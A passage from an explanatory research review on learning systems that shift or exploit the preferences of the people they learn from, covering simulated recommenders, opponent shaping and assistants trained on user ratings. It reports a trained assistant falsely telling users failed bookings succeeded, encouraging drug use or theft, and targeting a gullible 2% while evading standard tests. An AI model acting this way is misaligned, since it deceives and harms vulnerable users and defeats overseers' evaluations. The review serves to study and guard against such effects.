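Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article increased their interest in similar articles, and users returned more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate,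 so weaker ones would have looked safe. The researchers built the changes in users' interests and return rates into the simulation, so it can show that selection amplifies these changes but not how large they are among real readers.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of a longer horizon in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users followed a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. One recommender maximised engagement at the current step, and another maximised it over a series of steps. A third did the same as the second but lost reward for moving users away from their initial preferences and from the preferences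 they would have developed with random recommendations.

To measure the change, Carroll and colleagues calculated how much the items that users chose would have been worth to them at each reference point:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current step only** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| **Long horizon** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
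| **Long horizon with penalty** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but with items that would have had no value to the users before it changed them. Its success therefore depended on changing them, which is what the freezing test is designed to detect. The short-horizon recommender also changed its users, though less.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they acknowledge that some real settings may not. They also doubt that real preferences change as simply as their model assumes.

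### Assistants trained on users' approval

Language-model assistants can learn from the ratings their users give them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The same model also played the users, but in one setting GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, supplied their ratings. After each batch of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

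The model had gone through safety training, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

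At first, all the users rewarded such replies. In a further experiment with therapy-like conversations, Williams and colleagues had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The user descriptions hinted at character traits, such as gullibility or independence. The model learned to encourage harm among the 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

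This is strong evidence that ordinary training on ratings can teach a model to recognise exploitable people, at least in simulation. It is weaker evidence of steering, because each therapy conversation had a single exchange and the simulated users' standards for giving a good rating never changed. The model identified and exploited a fixed weakness, so it did not need to forecast how anyone would learn.

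Another setting came closer to steering. Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues call this feedback unrealistic. They also tested conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training was too unstable to produce clearly more harm than one or two exchanges did. A stronger training method might produce more.

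They did not test the models on real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study with human participants in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers are correct.

### When people exploit the machine

People also learn to exploit programs. In Sundvall and Dyson (2022), *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, 40 people played rock-paper-scissors against two kinds of computer opponent. One chose at random. The other switched to the move that its previous move beats in 70% of rounds and chose at random in the rest. Participants knew that the computer would play in a certain way, but not which way.

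People won 33.4% of rounds against the random opponent and 49.4% against the predictable one. Someone who had fully worked out the rule would have won about 80%, so on average people gained roughly a third of the possible advantage within blocks of 90 rounds. A second experiment with a different rule gave similar results. Neither program learned, so these results measure how well people can beat a fixed policy, which is the least demanding of the abilities described at the start.

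If a program keeps training on people's behaviour, they can also act now to change what it does later. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that participants who know their behaviour will train a system may try to sway the result. This is a conjecture, but simulated taxpayers in work they review did learn to move income between tax years to pay less tax.

One person has little influence on a system that learns from many people. Someone who drives aggressively near a fleet of learning cars contributes very little to the fleet's next training set, and everyone else on the road shares the benefit. A coordinated group would have more influence, as would a single user of a system that adapts to each person separately. Williams and colleagues note that users could intentionally train such a system to behave harmfully with them alone, through their feedback or its memory of them.

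### Steering a group for its own benefit

The strongest evidence that steering can transfer from simulation to people comes from cases where it benefits them. Balaguer and colleagues' mechanism got groups to contribute more to a common pool. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a related experiment in which players began with unequal amounts, and the designers rewarded the mechanism for winning the players' votes.

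One player received 10 coins per round and the other three received between 2 and 10. Dividing the shared pool equally discouraged the richest player from contributing, while dividing it in proportion to contributions left the poorer majority dissatisfied. The researchers recorded people playing under simple rules, trained networks to imitate how these people played and voted, and used the imitations to train a mechanism for dividing the pool. It learned to reward players according to the share of their own money they contributed. It also returned almost nothing to those who gave little, so players no longer gained by keeping most of their money. New groups of people preferred it to the researchers' own rules and to mechanisms run by human players.

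Finding a good mechanism this way requires an accurate model of how people would behave under it, but the data for that model don't exist until people have used the mechanism. One solution is to repeat the process. Researchers started with a random mechanism, collected people's votes, trained imitations of those people and an improved mechanism, and then tested the improved mechanism on new people. After about seven cycles, the result was more popular than strong rules designed by people. This worked in a short game with small stakes, where another cycle takes little time or money.

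*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applied Advantage Alignment to a larger simulated economy. Five companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change, and three investors decide which companies to fund, over a century. Climate disasters become more likely unless companies spend enough, and each disaster reduces their capital.

With its original settings, the simulation was barely a dilemma, since even investors who cared almost exclusively about the environment did not change the outcome. The researchers therefore made each dollar of spending 70 times as effective. Agents trained with PPO then spent more than necessary and concentrated capital in a few companies. Advantage Alignment agents reached the same final climate risk with less spending, ended with more total wealth and spread investment more evenly. They also outperformed PPO agents rewarded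 for everyone's combined earnings, which did poorly with more than two companies and two investors.

The paper attributes this success partly to reciprocity and partly to an estimation error early in training. An improving agent tends to underestimate its future rewards, so its past advantages are positive on average. The shaping term then favours whatever helps the other agents, much as a shared reward would. The bias fades as the estimates improve, but by then the agents may have settled into cooperation.

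All the companies used one shared set of parameters, and all the investors used another. The simulation therefore shows what could happen if everyone adopted the algorithm, but not that one company could steer competitors that learn differently, or that a government could use the resulting policies unchanged.

### Safeguards and how they fail

The simplest protection is to shorten the agent's horizon, the period over which reward counts. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, this reduced engagement by about a quarter, from 7.49 to 5.71. It also made the changes in users smaller but did not prevent them. Selection between versions can restore the longer horizon, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, so a developer would also have to limit the period used for choosing versions. A short horizon does not protect against a model that exploits people within a single reply.

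Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent learners from profiting from their own influence by moving them between copies of the environment, so that a learner's cooperation would benefit whichever learner came next. The method removed most of the unwanted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not work in the news simulation. It would also be hard to use in personalised services, which depend on keeping the same user.

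A penalty for changing people permits a long horizon, but someone must decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues' penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. It would also discourage a recommender from introducing someone to a new interest they would later be glad to have, because it counts any departure from the reference points as a loss.

### Testing before release

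Developers could test a system against simulated learners before releasing it, but the results would depend on the quality of the simulation. Carroll and colleagues tried this with a model of users trained on 7,500 recorded sequences of ten interactions each. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but made the unpenalised long-horizon one look safer than it was. Under users' initial preferences, the items chosen with that recommender were worth −0.08, while the model's estimate was 1.28. An adversary trained by Dezfouli and colleagues lost most of its advantage against a different kind of learner, so testing with the wrong kind could also make a dangerous system look harmless.

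Tests can easily miss a model that harms only a small share of users. If a model harms only the most vulnerable 2%, a test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Even if the model harms every vulnerable user, the average rate of harm will be only 2%. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and one that targeted 2% of users. They recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which outside evaluators usually cannot obtain.

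Attempts to correct the training data had mixed results. Safety examples improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking at all, a form of deception that was harder to detect.

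### Limits on live learning, and disclosure

A developer can also stop a system from updating on live interactions. The developer then loses free feedback, and the system improves more slowly. The system can no longer discover new ways to influence people by trial and error, but it can still use those it learned beforehand. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary entirely in simulation, and it steered people without further updates. A system with a memory can also adapt to each person while its weights stay fixed.

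Freezing also disadvantages the system, because people can keep probing a policy that never changes. The system therefore needs to learn to retaliate or refuse before its updates stop, as the Advantage Alignment language model did.

Disclosure could mean telling people that they are dealing with a machine, that it learns from them, or how it makes decisions. Telling people they faced a machine backfired in the extortion experiment described earlier, where students who knew their opponent was a computer gave in more. Telling people that their behaviour trains the system could encourage the strategic behaviour that Tacchetti and colleagues expect. Publishing the exact rules makes a system easier to exploit, which may be one reason search engines generally don't publish how they set minimum prices. But bidders who can read the rules can also see whether the minimum depends on their past bids.

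Understandable rules are easier to disclose. The designers of the vote-winning mechanism gave it no memory so that they could describe and display its policy. This limits what it can do and also prevents it from tracking how a particular person is learning.

### A warning, or an effect that fades outside the laboratory

These results can be read as a warning of large-scale manipulation. In simulation, common training methods have produced systems that change preferences and single out vulnerable users without being programmed to do either. The vulnerable group in Williams and colleagues' experiment was 2% of users, which would be 2 million people on a service with 100 million. Such a service also has far more experience to learn from than any laboratory, and a plan that works on one user can work on everyone who responds the same way.

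The opposing reading is that noise, larger groups and the freedom to leave make steering much harder outside the laboratory. People respond to many influences besides the system, so it is hard to tell which of its actions changed their behaviour. Kim and colleagues found opponents harder to influence when their updates were noisy, and Souly and colleagues' shapers were less effective in larger groups. People can also avoid a partner that treats them badly, whereas a simulated learner has to continue.

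These obstacles affect some systems more than others. Noise matters less to a system that can average over millions of users. Souly and colleagues' shapers struggled because one action affected the whole group, but a recommender can treat each user differently. People can protect themselves by leaving, but this reduces the system's reward only if that reward depends on keeping them. In the news simulation, departures left an audience that was easier to predict, whereas a seller competing for customers has more to lose when they leave.

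The warning is therefore best supported for systems that deal with many people individually and learn from their immediate reactions, though most of that evidence is about exploiting weaknesses people already have. It is less certain that systems can steer how people learn over weeks or months, because this requires training methods that remain stable over long periods and simulations that stay accurate as people change.

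Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have on preferences in practice. A platform could measure this by randomly assigning users to a recommender with a short or long horizon, then giving both groups the same neutral feed. If the groups still chose differently, the recommenders would have changed the users and not just the options they were shown. The experiment would expose some users to the influence it was measuring.
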